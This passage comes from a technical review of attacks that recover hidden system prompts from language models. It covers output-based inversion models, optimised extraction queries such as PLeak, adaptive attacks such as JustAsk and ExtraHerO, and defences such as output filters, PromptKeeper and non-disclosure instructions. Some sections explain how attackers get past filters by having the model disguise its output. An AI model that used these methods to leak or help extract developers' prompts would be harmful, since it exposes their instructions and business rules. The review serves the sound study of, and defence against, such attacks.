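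*DORY* doesn't report accuracy by prompt length, but its results weakly suggest that longer prompts are harder to recover. Of its three prompt collections, Self-Instruct had the largest share of prompts over 20 tokens, and DORY's BLEU-1 score was lowest on it for all three target models. DORY's average lead over few-shot guessing was also smallest on Self-Instruct, at 8.1 points, compared with 11.9 on the mathematical questions and 12.5 on Alpaca. The collections also differ in subject, so length may not be the reason.

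Ye and colleagues don't fill the gap, since even the detailed results in their appendix leave out DORY.

Nazir and colleagues compared their method directly with DORY, using Llama-2-7B Chat as the target. Their method scored 80.5 BLEU on Alpaca and 80.2 on Self-Instruct, while DORY scored 22.6 and 11.2. They took DORY's scores from its paper and tested their own method on other prompts from the same collections. The comparison favors their method because their inversion model had trained on two million instructions that included both collections, and it uses thousands of token probabilities at each position where DORY needs only one. The results show how much training and extra access help with short instructions, but they don't measure how well DORY recovers long prompts.

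### Using many varied answers

An attacker who can query the product can collect more answers. The method output2prompt, by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, is built around this idea:

1. The attacker collects 64 short outputs. For a system prompt, these come from four harmless requests for 16 items each: descriptions of the assistant, questions a user could ask it, situations where it would be useful, and comparisons with ChatGPT.
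2. The encoder of T5, a small language model, turns each output into a series of vectors. It processes the outputs separately, so the memory it needs grows in proportion to their number instead of its square.
3. The attacker joins all the vectors end to end.
4. T5's decoder, the part that generates text, uses them to write the prompt one token at a time.

The researchers trained the system on outputs paired with the prompts that produced them. They used 30,000 user prompts for one version and 25,000 system prompts for another.

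Recovery accuracy depends on the variety of the outputs as well as their number. Lowering the target model's temperature from 1.5 to 1, which makes its sampling less random, reduced BLEU on user prompts from 56.9 to 45.0. Increasing the number of outputs from 64 to 256 raised BLEU by only 0.9. Once the outputs include everything that usually appears, further samples mostly repeat it.

A simple calculation shows the limit. If each output has an independent probability q of revealing a rule, the chance that at least one of n outputs reveals it is

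1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A rule that shows up in 10% of outputs has a 57% chance of appearing at least once in 8 outputs and a 99.9% chance in 64. A rule that shows up once in a thousand outputs has only a 6% chance of appearing in 64. If none of the questions can trigger the rule, collecting more outputs doesn't help.

Asking the assistant to describe itself can partly get around this, because it may mention rules that no customer has triggered. The bicycle bot might list warranty questions among the things it can help with, but that wouldn't reveal that it has to send warranty claims to the manager.

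Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov also tested output2prompt on prompts of different lengths, after training it on prompts of about 200 tokens. These tests are the most direct measurements of how length affects recovery from outputs.

| Average prompt length | Average length of recovered prompt | BLEU | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 tokens | 173 tokens | 24.7 | 97.8 |
| 192 tokens | 182 tokens | 36.7 | 97.8 |
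| 277 tokens | 191 tokens | 26.6 | 97.7 |
| 433 tokens | 204 tokens | 14.0 | 97.4 |

The model wrote about 200 tokens regardless of prompt length, so it padded short prompts and condensed long ones. Cosine similarity barely changed, even though a 204-token guess can contain at most 47% of a 433-token prompt.

BLEU's penalty for short guesses can account for the whole decline on the longer prompts. For the longest group, the penalty is about exp(1 − 433/204) = 0.33, so the score without it would be roughly 43. The same calculation gives about 42 for the 277-token prompts and 39 for the 192-token ones. These figures are approximate because they use average lengths. The model's guesses for long prompts were apparently too short, but the text they did contain was as accurate as in its guesses for medium prompts.

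Raising the length limit above 256 tokens, which is less than 4% of a 7,000-token prompt, and training on longer prompts could fix that problem. But a model that writes more without more evidence will have to make up the rest.

The training prompts were also unusually predictable, since GPT-3.5 had written all of them to one set of instructions. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, BLEU was 6.4, compared with 36.8 on the synthetic ones. Length can't be the only reason for the drop, because the score was even lower (2.1) on role descriptions about a paragraph long. Fine-tuning on 50 of those role descriptions raised that score to 14.7, so much of the loss there came from an unfamiliar style. Fine-tuning didn't help with the GPT Store prompts.

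### Reusing the target model

Ye and colleagues call their own method Inv2A, short for Invariant Inverse Attacker. It rests on the hypothesis that a model able to turn prompts into answers already contains much of what is needed to turn answers back into prompts. Feeding the answers straight back into the model doesn't work, with a BLEU score of only 4.75 in a test on GPT-2. Inv2A therefore processes them first:

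1. The attacker collects one answer to a hidden user prompt, or eight answers produced under a hidden system prompt.
2. A T5 encoder processes each answer separately, and an extra layer converts the result into vectors that the target model can take as input.
3. The attacker adds the target model's own vectors for the words of the answers.
4. The target model, with its weights unchanged, generates the prompt from all these vectors.

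In the first phase of training, the encoder learns to produce similar vectors for answers from the same prompt and dissimilar vectors for answers from different prompts. In the second, the encoder and the extra layer learn from known pairs of answers and prompts. Ye and colleagues say the encoder removes noise, but this is unrelated to DORY's noise step and doesn't use token probabilities.

An optional final stage paraphrases an answer several times, recovers a prompt from each version, and selects the version whose recovered prompt makes the original answer most probable. This stage raised BLEU only from 35.20 to 35.97, and the main results don't include it.

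Other tests by Ye and colleagues cast some doubt on the hypothesis. When they replaced the target model with Qwen2 in the last step, BLEU fell only from 35.20 to 33.38, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on reusing the same model. Leaving out the vectors for the answers' own words reduced BLEU much further, to 16.46. Inv2A evidently relies heavily on the wording of the answers, as DORY does.

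The first training phase might also reduce accuracy on long prompts. The trained encoder's vectors for answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 97 out of 100, compared with 82 for the target model's own vectors. The phase helped slightly in the tests, where leaving it out lowered the score by 1.3 BLEU points. But if only one of eight answers reflects the warranty rule, making its vectors more like those of the other seven could weaken the only evidence for that rule. Ye and colleagues didn't test this.

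### User prompts and system prompts

In Ye and colleagues' main results, every inversion method had lower BLEU scores on system prompts than on user prompts. The judged score is the percentage of recovered prompts that GPT-4o rated as likely to produce outputs similar to those of the original prompt.

| Method | BLEU, user | BLEU, system | Judged, user | Judged, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, GPT-3.5 | 15.51 | 7.77 | 50.41 | 43.40 |
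| Few-shot, GPT-4o | 26.75 | 11.00 | 65.39 | 72.80 |
| output2prompt | 35.34 | 21.25 | 59.46 | 79.20 |
| Inv2A | 41.78 | 24.34 | 74.46 | 94.20 |

Few-shot guessing is the closest test of DORY here, because DORY's draft is a few-shot guess. With GPT-4o, its BLEU score was 59% lower on system prompts than on user prompts. The scores of output2prompt and Inv2A were about 40% lower, even though both methods had eight answers for each system prompt and only one for each user prompt.

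Ye and colleagues attribute the decline to longer and more complex prompts, which specify details such as a role, a tone and an area of knowledge. That is plausible, but the two settings also used different collections of prompts. The user score is an average over eight collections, and the mathematical questions raise it considerably. Inv2A scored 84.88 on them and averaged 35.6 on the other seven collections. For the user prompts, the researchers had also fine-tuned the target model, Llama-2-7B Chat, on each collection to follow its prompts more closely, which may have made the answers more revealing.

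Some short prompts were just as hard to recover. On Self-Instruct, Inv2A scored 24.78, about the same as on system prompts, while output2prompt and few-shot GPT-4o did worse than on system prompts. Ye and colleagues note that Self-Instruct prompts often constrain the logic or format of the answer. The number of separate requirements may therefore matter more than the number of words. Ye and colleagues also found that BLEU tended to fall as user prompts got longer, but they had very few long ones.

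The judged score, however, rose for most methods. Inv2A's rose by almost 20 points, although its exact-match rate fell from 10.43% to 0.40%, or two prompts out of 500. The system prompts are mostly broad descriptions of a chatbot's purpose, and two such descriptions can easily seem equivalent. In one printed example, the prompt describes a companion for older people that can remind them about appointments and medication. The recovered version has the right name, purpose and friendly tone, but it leaves out the reminders and adds conversations about current events.

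### Prompts that the answers can't distinguish

Probability theory makes it clearer what more answers can and can't do. Suppose an attacker has asked questions u₁, …, uₙ and received answers y₁, …, yₙ. If each question starts a new conversation, the probability that the hidden prompt is x is proportional to

P(x) × P(y₁ | x, u₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, uₙ).

P(x) is how plausible the prompt was before the attacker saw any answers, and each other factor is the probability of an answer under that prompt.

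Two versions of the bicycle bot's prompt might differ only in the warranty rule. If the rule doesn't affect any of the answers, all the later factors are the same for both versions, so their relative probability depends only on P(x), however many answers the attacker collects. An inversion model can then infer the rule only from what prompts usually contain, which may be why the recovered companion prompt sounds so generic.

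Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a prompt that makes the model act as a historical analyst, but switch to a futuristic technologist if the user enters a particular keyword. If no query contains the keyword, their method would recover only the historical analyst role. They also warn that the method may fail to recover the exact examples in a prompt.

Short prompts can have the same problem. In another of their examples, the hidden prompt asks which energy source is nonrenewable and gives the options solar, wind and coal. All three printed answers say coal, and one mentions that there were options, but none names solar or wind. Any other pair of renewable sources would fit these answers about as well.

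Someone copying a product needs only a prompt that always produces the same answers as the original. But the copied bicycle bot could match the original on eight questions and still mishandle a warranty claim.

### Near-exact recovery and what it requires

An unused rule may not affect the text of an answer, but it can still change the token probabilities slightly. Nazir and colleagues use those probabilities at many successive positions in the answer, partly because some of the prompt becomes recoverable only as the answer continues. In one of their examples, the words "felt" and "afraid" were recoverable only after several tokens of output. On a set of coding prompts, using 32 positions instead of 16 raised exact recovery from 23.4% to 56.7%.

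System messages were much harder to recover than ordinary instructions: the best version of their method scored 79.4 BLEU on instructions but only 10.8 on GPT Store prompts. Nazir and colleagues think this is because training discourages models from revealing their system messages. The mismatch between GPT Store prompts and the instructions used to train the inversion model probably contributed too. Fine-tuning it on just 50 GPT Store prompts raised token F1 from 34.1 to 43.7.

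A 2026 method, previous-token prediction, needs only the text of one answer. In *PTP*, the attacker has the target model continue from every token in its vocabulary, then reverses the resulting sequences and trains a new model on them to predict the preceding token. After some fine-tuning on real prompts, the new model can continue a reversed answer backwards into the prompt. For a target model with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, one round of training data takes 38 million generated tokens, or about an hour on one A100 graphics processor.

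On 100 prompts from ShareGPT, with the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the target, this method scored 63.08 on BLEU, compared with 40.59 for the best version of output2prompt. Output2prompt scored slightly higher on ROUGE-L and cosine similarity. The prompts were only about 25 to 30 tokens long, so "near-exact" in the paper's title doesn't apply to prompts as long as modern system prompts. When the target was Llama-2-7B Chat, the method's BLEU score fell to 17.

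The method can also generate several candidate prompts for one answer. In an example about competitors' pricing, it produced seven, one of which matched the original exactly. Someone with only the answer would still have to work out which candidate was the original.

The best results on long prompts come from attackers who can see a model's internal states, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried to recover prompts from these states. In their main attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and starts with placeholder vectors in place of the prompt's tokens. The attacker runs the early layers on these vectors, adjusts the vectors until the resulting states match the observed ones, then picks the token closest to each vector.

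This process becomes unstable for deep layers, so Dong and colleagues build each vector from about 4,000 basic components instead of searching more than 120,000 tokens. They recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a token F1 of 86.88. This was only one prompt, and the errors could still affect important details, but it was about nine times as long as the prompts in the longest group of the output2prompt test. A trained inversion model that did not use the weights reached 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

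| Method | What the attacker needs | Length of prompts tested |
|---|---|---|
| *PTP* | Text of one answer, many queries for training, and the target's tokenizer for exact recovery | About 25 to 30 tokens |
| Nazir and colleagues | Thousands of token probabilities at each position, and a trained inversion model | Mostly short instructions, some system messages |
| Dong and colleagues | Internal states, plus the weights for the strongest attack | Up to 4,112 tokens |

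A model's internal states remain informative for long prompts because it computes a separate vector for every token. In Llama-3-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a 4,112-token prompt produces almost 17 million numbers at each layer. This total grows with the prompt, but the answer to a question about the price of a bicycle service stays about the same length.

Access to internal states doesn't guarantee accurate recovery, however. On short prompts to Llama 2, Dong and colleagues recovered 52.6% exactly from the second layer but only 4.0% from the last, while output2prompt recovered 16.2% from text alone. The difficulty may lie in the search, since the information can survive to the last layer. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered up to 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2. The rate rose from 66.9% as they considered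 more candidate tokens, so most of the errors had been near misses.

Exact recovery also has theoretical support. According to the summary in *PTP*, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou and colleagues, 2025) argues that different token sequences lead to different internal states, and gives a method that provably reconstructs the exact input. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that many of a model's component operations can't be reversed for arbitrary inputs, but describes language models as invertible in practice on ordinary language.

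A product's users don't normally see the model's internal states, but a company auditing the model for safety might, and in distributed inference, the machines that host some of the model's layers have to process them. These states are stronger evidence of the prompt than the answer's text. For example, the prompts "3-1" and "1+1" may produce the same answer, but the internal states can be used to distinguish them.

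## Adaptive querying and the defences tested against it

Users of a product can't read the model's internal states, so recovering a long prompt usually depends on sending better queries. In later attacks, attackers adapt their queries, either by tuning them in advance or by using each reply to choose what to try next. Researchers have tested several defences against these attacks. The most common is an instruction to keep the prompt secret, which looks effective in some studies and nearly useless in others.

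### Optimising a query on growing prefixes

*PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses an algorithm to search for the attack query. The attacker builds imitation products from an open-weight model and some known prompts, then looks for a string of tokens that makes the model likely to repeat those prompts. Searching for a query that works on whole prompts at once tends to get stuck on a poor solution, so PLeak starts with only the first few tokens of each prompt and lengthens the target in steps. The opening matters most because a model that has started copying a text tends to continue.

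The attacker sends several optimised queries to the real app and keeps the longest text that two replies share. On 50 apps from the platform Poe, this recovered 68% of prompts exactly, compared with 20% for the handwritten queries of Zhang and colleagues. A single optimised query recovered 42%.

The search itself may explain less of PLeak's advantage than these figures suggest. On Poe, PLeak also had the model alter its output in a way the attacker could undo, in case the service was blocking the prompt's own wording. Hui and colleagues estimate that this raised the share of replies containing the full prompt by about 50 points, to 72%. Without it, PLeak's share would have been close to the 24% that the handwritten queries achieved.

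The Poe prompts averaged only 97 tokens. In a separate test, exact recovery fell when the researchers lengthened prompts by adding up to four worked examples. Queries optimised on other sets recovered 81% on a set of prompts averaging 190 tokens, a weaker result that the researchers also attribute to length. But recovery was even lower, at 50% and 64%, on two sets with prompts of 50 to 60 tokens. The similarity between the attacker's practice prompts and the real one seems to matter more than length in this range.

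### Choosing approaches by past success

JustAsk, the attack by Zheng and colleagues, chooses among 28 handwritten approaches. Half take a single message and half take a whole conversation. The approaches stay the same throughout, and the attack learns only which ones to use. It gives each approach s the score

score(s) = r + c√(ln N / n),

where r is the approach's success rate so far, n is the number of times the attack has tried it, N is the total number of attempts, and c is a constant, set to √2. The second term is a bonus for approaches with little evidence. After ten attempts, an approach that worked three times out of six scores 1.38, while one that failed on its only attempt scores 2.15 and gets the next turn.

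This rule normally tries every option once before repeating any. With 28 approaches and a limit of 20 attempts per model, it would never repeat one, so it could hardly learn from success on a new target. Any early advantage must come from elsewhere, perhaps from records of earlier targets or from the attacking model's reasoning about which approach suits the product.

A test on Claude Sonnet 4 compared JustAsk with simpler strategies. The scores are the best similarity to a known prompt within each budget.

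| Strategy | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no special approaches | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Random choice of approach | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| JustAsk | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

Repeating a plain request didn't improve its results, but it still did best with three attempts. By ten attempts, random choice had nearly caught up with JustAsk. A real attacker would do worse than these figures, because picking the best attempt requires knowing the true prompt. JustAsk stops when an attempt counts as a success. Without the true prompt, it judges success by whether extractions agree, but they can also agree when the model repeats a stock description of itself.

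Zheng and colleagues also ran the attacking agent with and without the JustAsk framework on six other models, three times each. The framework helped on five of the six, but on four models the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. The clearest gain was on Llama 4 Scout, from 0.73 to 0.92.

The comparison with older attacks is mixed too. With a 1,168-token prompt and three attempts, JustAsk scored between 0.727 and 0.812 on four models. Raccoon, a catalogue of handwritten queries, scored higher on three of them, reaching as high as 0.950. On GPT-4o, the hardest target, JustAsk scored 0.727 and Raccoon scored 0.701. JustAsk also had the advantage of doing about equally well on all four models.

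On five production systems, JustAsk averaged 0.703, against 0.606 for Raccoon, 0.503 for PLeak and 0.420 for output2prompt, a trained inversion model. (The tables label output2prompt "Zhang et al.", after Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, but it is not the direct querying method of Zhang and colleagues.) Adding Raccoon's queries to JustAsk's own raised the average to 0.724. However, only Gemini CLI and Codex CLI have public source code, and the paper doesn't explain what it compared the other three extractions with.

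### Recovering a prompt part by part

ExtraHerO, by Li and colleagues, is the attack most clearly designed for long prompts. It starts from a template of what an agent's prompt usually contains, such as a role, a workflow, tools and an output format. One model compares the replies with the template and lists what is missing, and another uses that list to write the next query. The attack first tries to recover a rough outline this way, then each part. It stops or restarts depending on how much new text the replies add.

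The table compares it with two simpler attacks on the 150 chatbot prompts, using GPT-4o.

| Attack | Similarity in meaning | Structural keywords | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and repeated requests | 49.82 | 16.53 | 18.31 |
| Supplying the likely first words | 60.90 | 19.96 | 19.79 |
| ExtraHerO | 75.07 | 30.89 | 16.54 |

ExtraHerO recovers more of the prompt's content but slightly less of its wording, so it is more useful for copying a product than for publishing the product's prompt.

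Much of the gain in similarity comes from failing less often. The first-words attack has a mean BERTScore of 72.91 and a standard deviation of 30.03, which is consistent with about 15% of its attempts scoring zero. ExtraHerO's standard deviation is only 2.79, so it almost never failed outright. Without the failed attempts, the first-words attack averages about 71 on similarity and 23 on keywords. Leaving them out removes nearly three-quarters of ExtraHerO's lead on similarity, but only about a third of its lead on keywords.

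It is less clear that the gains come from working part by part. In a component test, a simple attack recovered 0.96% of the keywords, and repeatedly refining the queries raised this to 17.08%. Adding the division into parts reduced it to 13.55%, and adding the stopping and restarting rules as well raised it to 21.47%. Three of these versions also have the same similarity score, 75.03, which is odd for attacks that supposedly sent different queries. The results also don't show whether ExtraHerO stops the decline that Li and colleagues found over their five levels of complexity, because the main comparison gives only averages over all 150 prompts.

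Across the six agents, ExtraHerO's keyword recall ranged from 4.00% on SeeAct to 76.92% on MobileAgent. On AppAgent, it recovered 33.33% of the keywords, including the functions for tapping, typing and swiping, and the three swipe distances. The other attacks mostly recovered nothing, although one matched ExtraHerO on BrowserUse.

These percentages seem to come from short keyword lists. Finding 10 of 13 keywords would give 76.92%, and finding 1 of 25 would give 4.00%. The model that writes the lists may also have made a new one for each attack, since no list of fewer than 100 keywords could give both of the scores reported for the agent UFO, 17.07% and 3.33%. Small differences between attacks on the same agent therefore mean little.

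### Filtering the output

Before sending an answer, a service can check whether it contains the hidden prompt. The five-token filter of Zhang and colleagues stopped ordinary attack queries, but how well it worked against requests for disguised output depended on the model. The table gives the percentage of prompts recovered at least approximately, averaged over three sets of prompts.

| Model | No filter | Filter, with disguised output |
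|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 67.9 | 0.1 |
| Vicuna 1.3, 33B | 93.5 | 35.2 |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 95.2 | 72.3 |

The researchers tried two simple disguises, and the models failed at the harder one. Current models follow instructions to disguise text far more reliably, so an exact-match filter probably protects them less than it protected Llama 2.

Hui and colleagues tested a less strict filter on the Poe apps. It deletes the prompt's sentences from an answer and sends the rest. PLeak still recovered 34% of the prompts in full, down from 72%, while the handwritten queries recovered 10% or less.

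### Checking whether an answer depends on the prompt

*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) checks for statistical signs of the prompt instead of its words. The service computes M, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens given the hidden prompt and the user's query. M is DORY's LN-PE with the sign reversed, so a defender can detect clues to the prompt with the same quantity an attacker uses to find them.

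In advance, the service collects the M values of answers that the model wrote with the prompt and of answers it wrote without it. It then compares how likely the new value is under each distribution:

Λ = g_with(M) / g_without(M).

If Λ is below a cutoff, the answer looks independent of the prompt and the service sends it. Otherwise, the service discards the answer and generates another under a dummy prompt, a bland text of similar length.

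When a defence detects a leak, sending a replacement response is safer than refusing, because a refusal gives the attacker a clue. In one demonstration, the hidden prompt told an email assistant to write at most 100 words, and the attacker had the model state various guesses at the limit. A version of the defence that returned nothing when it detected a leak did so only for guesses near 100, which revealed the limit. The version that used a dummy prompt repeated every guess, so its responses didn't single out the correct one.

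Jiang and colleagues tested several defences on 79 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The attack queries are requests for the prompt, and the answers to the ordinary queries are the input to output2prompt.

| Defence | Attack queries, cosine similarity | Attack queries, BLEU | Ordinary queries, cosine similarity | Ordinary queries, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
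| None | 91.0 | 31.0 | 90.9 | 33.6 |
| Rewriting suspicious queries | 89.3 | 23.0 | 90.9 | 31.9 |
| Instruction not to disclose | 90.0 | 31.9 | 89.0 | 31.5 |
| Replacing answers too similar to the prompt | 78.7 | 8.1 | 89.1 | 31.2 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 1.2 | 85.0 | 24.5 |
| No hidden prompt at all | 73.2 | 0.3 | 83.0 | 22.0 |

PromptKeeper does about as well against attack queries as having no prompt to leak. It also helps against recovery from ordinary answers, where the other defences do almost nothing. Its protection against output2prompt was weaker on Mistral-7B, where it removed about 60% of the excess token F1 over the no-prompt case, compared with nearly 80% on Llama.

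The effect on ordinary users is hard to judge without knowing what share of their answers the defence replaces. Any answer that follows the prompt also depends on it, and the researchers set the cutoff so that only 5% of answers written with the prompt would pass as independent of it. Taken literally, this means the service replaces about 95% of ordinary answers with ones that ignore its instructions. But Jiang and colleagues report that the answers still followed the prompt well, as judged by GPT-4, so the test may flag fewer answers in practice.

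PromptKeeper is also a poor fit for current products. The service has to compute the probability of text that the model wrote without the prompt, which few closed models allow. The reference distributions apply to one fixed prompt, so an agent that loads instructions as it works would need new distributions for each combination of instructions. And because M is an average, one leaked rule in a long answer might hardly change it.

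### Telling the model not to disclose its prompt

An instruction to keep the prompt secret is the cheapest defence, and the results for it look contradictory.

| Study | Model | Measure | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ExtraHerO | GPT-4o | Structural keywords | 49.90 | 14.60 |
| Li and colleagues, ExtraHerO | GPT-4o | Similarity in meaning | 81.41 | 72.64 |
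| Zheng and colleagues | Four frontier models | Cosine similarity | 71.9 | 67.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Cosine similarity | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | BLEU | 31.0 | 31.9 |

The first two studies disagree mostly because of their choice of measure. For the same attack and instruction, keyword recall fell by 71% and similarity by only 11%. The 6.0% fall that Zheng and colleagues found was also in similarity, so it may hide a much larger loss of specific content.

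Similarity can't fall very far, because even unrelated answers score high. In the Llama results, removing the whole prompt reduced similarity by only 20%, from 91.0 to 73.2. The lower limit depends on the embedding model and the prompts. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure theirs, but it is probably high, because their test prompts consisted largely of generic principles that a model would state anyway.

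The stronger defence was a notice of about 2,500 characters that described the known kinds of attack, with instructions to refuse them. It reduced similarity by 18.4%, from 0.719 to 0.587, with the largest drop on GPT-5.2 and the smallest on Claude Opus 4.5. Here too, the result could be a modest improvement or nearly complete protection, depending on the floor. The notice listed the same approaches that the attack used, so the test doesn't show how well it would work against a new one. The researchers also didn't measure how often the notice made the models refuse harmless questions.

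The Llama results genuinely disagree, because BLEU didn't fall either. Jiang and colleagues found that the instruction worked in only 18% of cases with attack queries. An 8-billion-parameter model may be worse than GPT-4o at following an instruction that a user contradicts.

The strength of the attack matters too. In a test by Hui and colleagues, the handwritten queries of Zhang and colleagues recovered 24.4% of the prompts against a similar instruction, while PLeak recovered 90.6%. Putting the prompt in quotation marks was a better defence, reducing PLeak's recovery rate to 48.5%. ExtraHerO, by contrast, lost its advantage in keyword recall when the instruction was in place, recovering 14.60% of the keywords compared with 14.81% for the first-words attack. Li and colleagues hadn't designed any of their attacks to get past a defence, so an attacker who adapted to the instruction would probably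 do better.

This kind of instruction is less reliable against attacks that infer the prompt from a model's answers to harmless questions. Of three such attacks on GPT-4o, two recovered slightly more keywords with the instruction than without it, while the third's keyword recovery fell from 19.80% to 12.79%.

Developers can also let a model search for better wording. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, add a protective text S after the prompt P and look for the version that minimises

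L = (1/β) × log Σₐ exp(β × recallₐ),

where recallₐ is the share of the prompt that attack query a recovers, measured by ROUGE-L, and β is 10. A candidate also has to keep the answers to normal questions close to their original quality. The sum covers 50 attack queries, and for large β the formula comes close to the worst of them. After each round, a model sees the best candidates so far with their scores and writes five more. This needs only ordinary access to the model, and the finished text adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer.

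The search can stop once L is below 0.65, even if a serious leak remains. If 49 queries recover nothing and one recovers 64% of the prompt, L is just under 0.65. Because ROUGE-L compares words, a leak in another language would score close to zero. A developer using this method should add a test for translated leaks and check the worst query directly.

### What a developer can rely on

Length is an unreliable defence. It makes a perfect copy less likely, but an attacker can ask about one section at a time, and someone looking for an exception to a safety rule needs only that exception. The 4% keyword recall on SeeAct is not a good reason to pad a prompt, because padding lowers the percentage recovered mainly by adding text to recover, and it doesn't hide the important rule any better. Padding also takes up space in the context window on every request.

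Developers also shouldn't depend on the model's refusals. Zheng and colleagues advise treating system prompts as effectively public and limiting what each part of an agent can do, so that a leak causes less damage. They also call for defences that follow a whole conversation instead of judging each message separately. That makes sense against attacks that build up gradually, though they didn't test such a defence.

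The usual advice to keep secrets out of prompts works well for passwords, access keys and customer data. The product's software can hold a key and make the request itself, so that the model receives only the result. Attack queries can't extract a key that was never in the input window. This may already be common practice. Zheng and colleagues dropped an earlier design that planted keys in the prompts, partly because real prompts rarely contain them.

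The same approach works for rules that control access or money. If the bicycle workshop's prompt includes a 10% discount for students who ask, anyone who learns the rule can claim to be a student. The rule can be public if the booking software checks for a valid student card.

The advice can't protect the prompt's value as a product. The model has to receive the role, the workflow and the carefully worded exceptions, and in an ordinary text prompt users can still copy them. Obfuscated prompts and system vectors avoid this, but only developers with access to the model's internals can use them. Other developers can make copying slower and less exact, but a determined user will probably still get a reasonable paraphrase.
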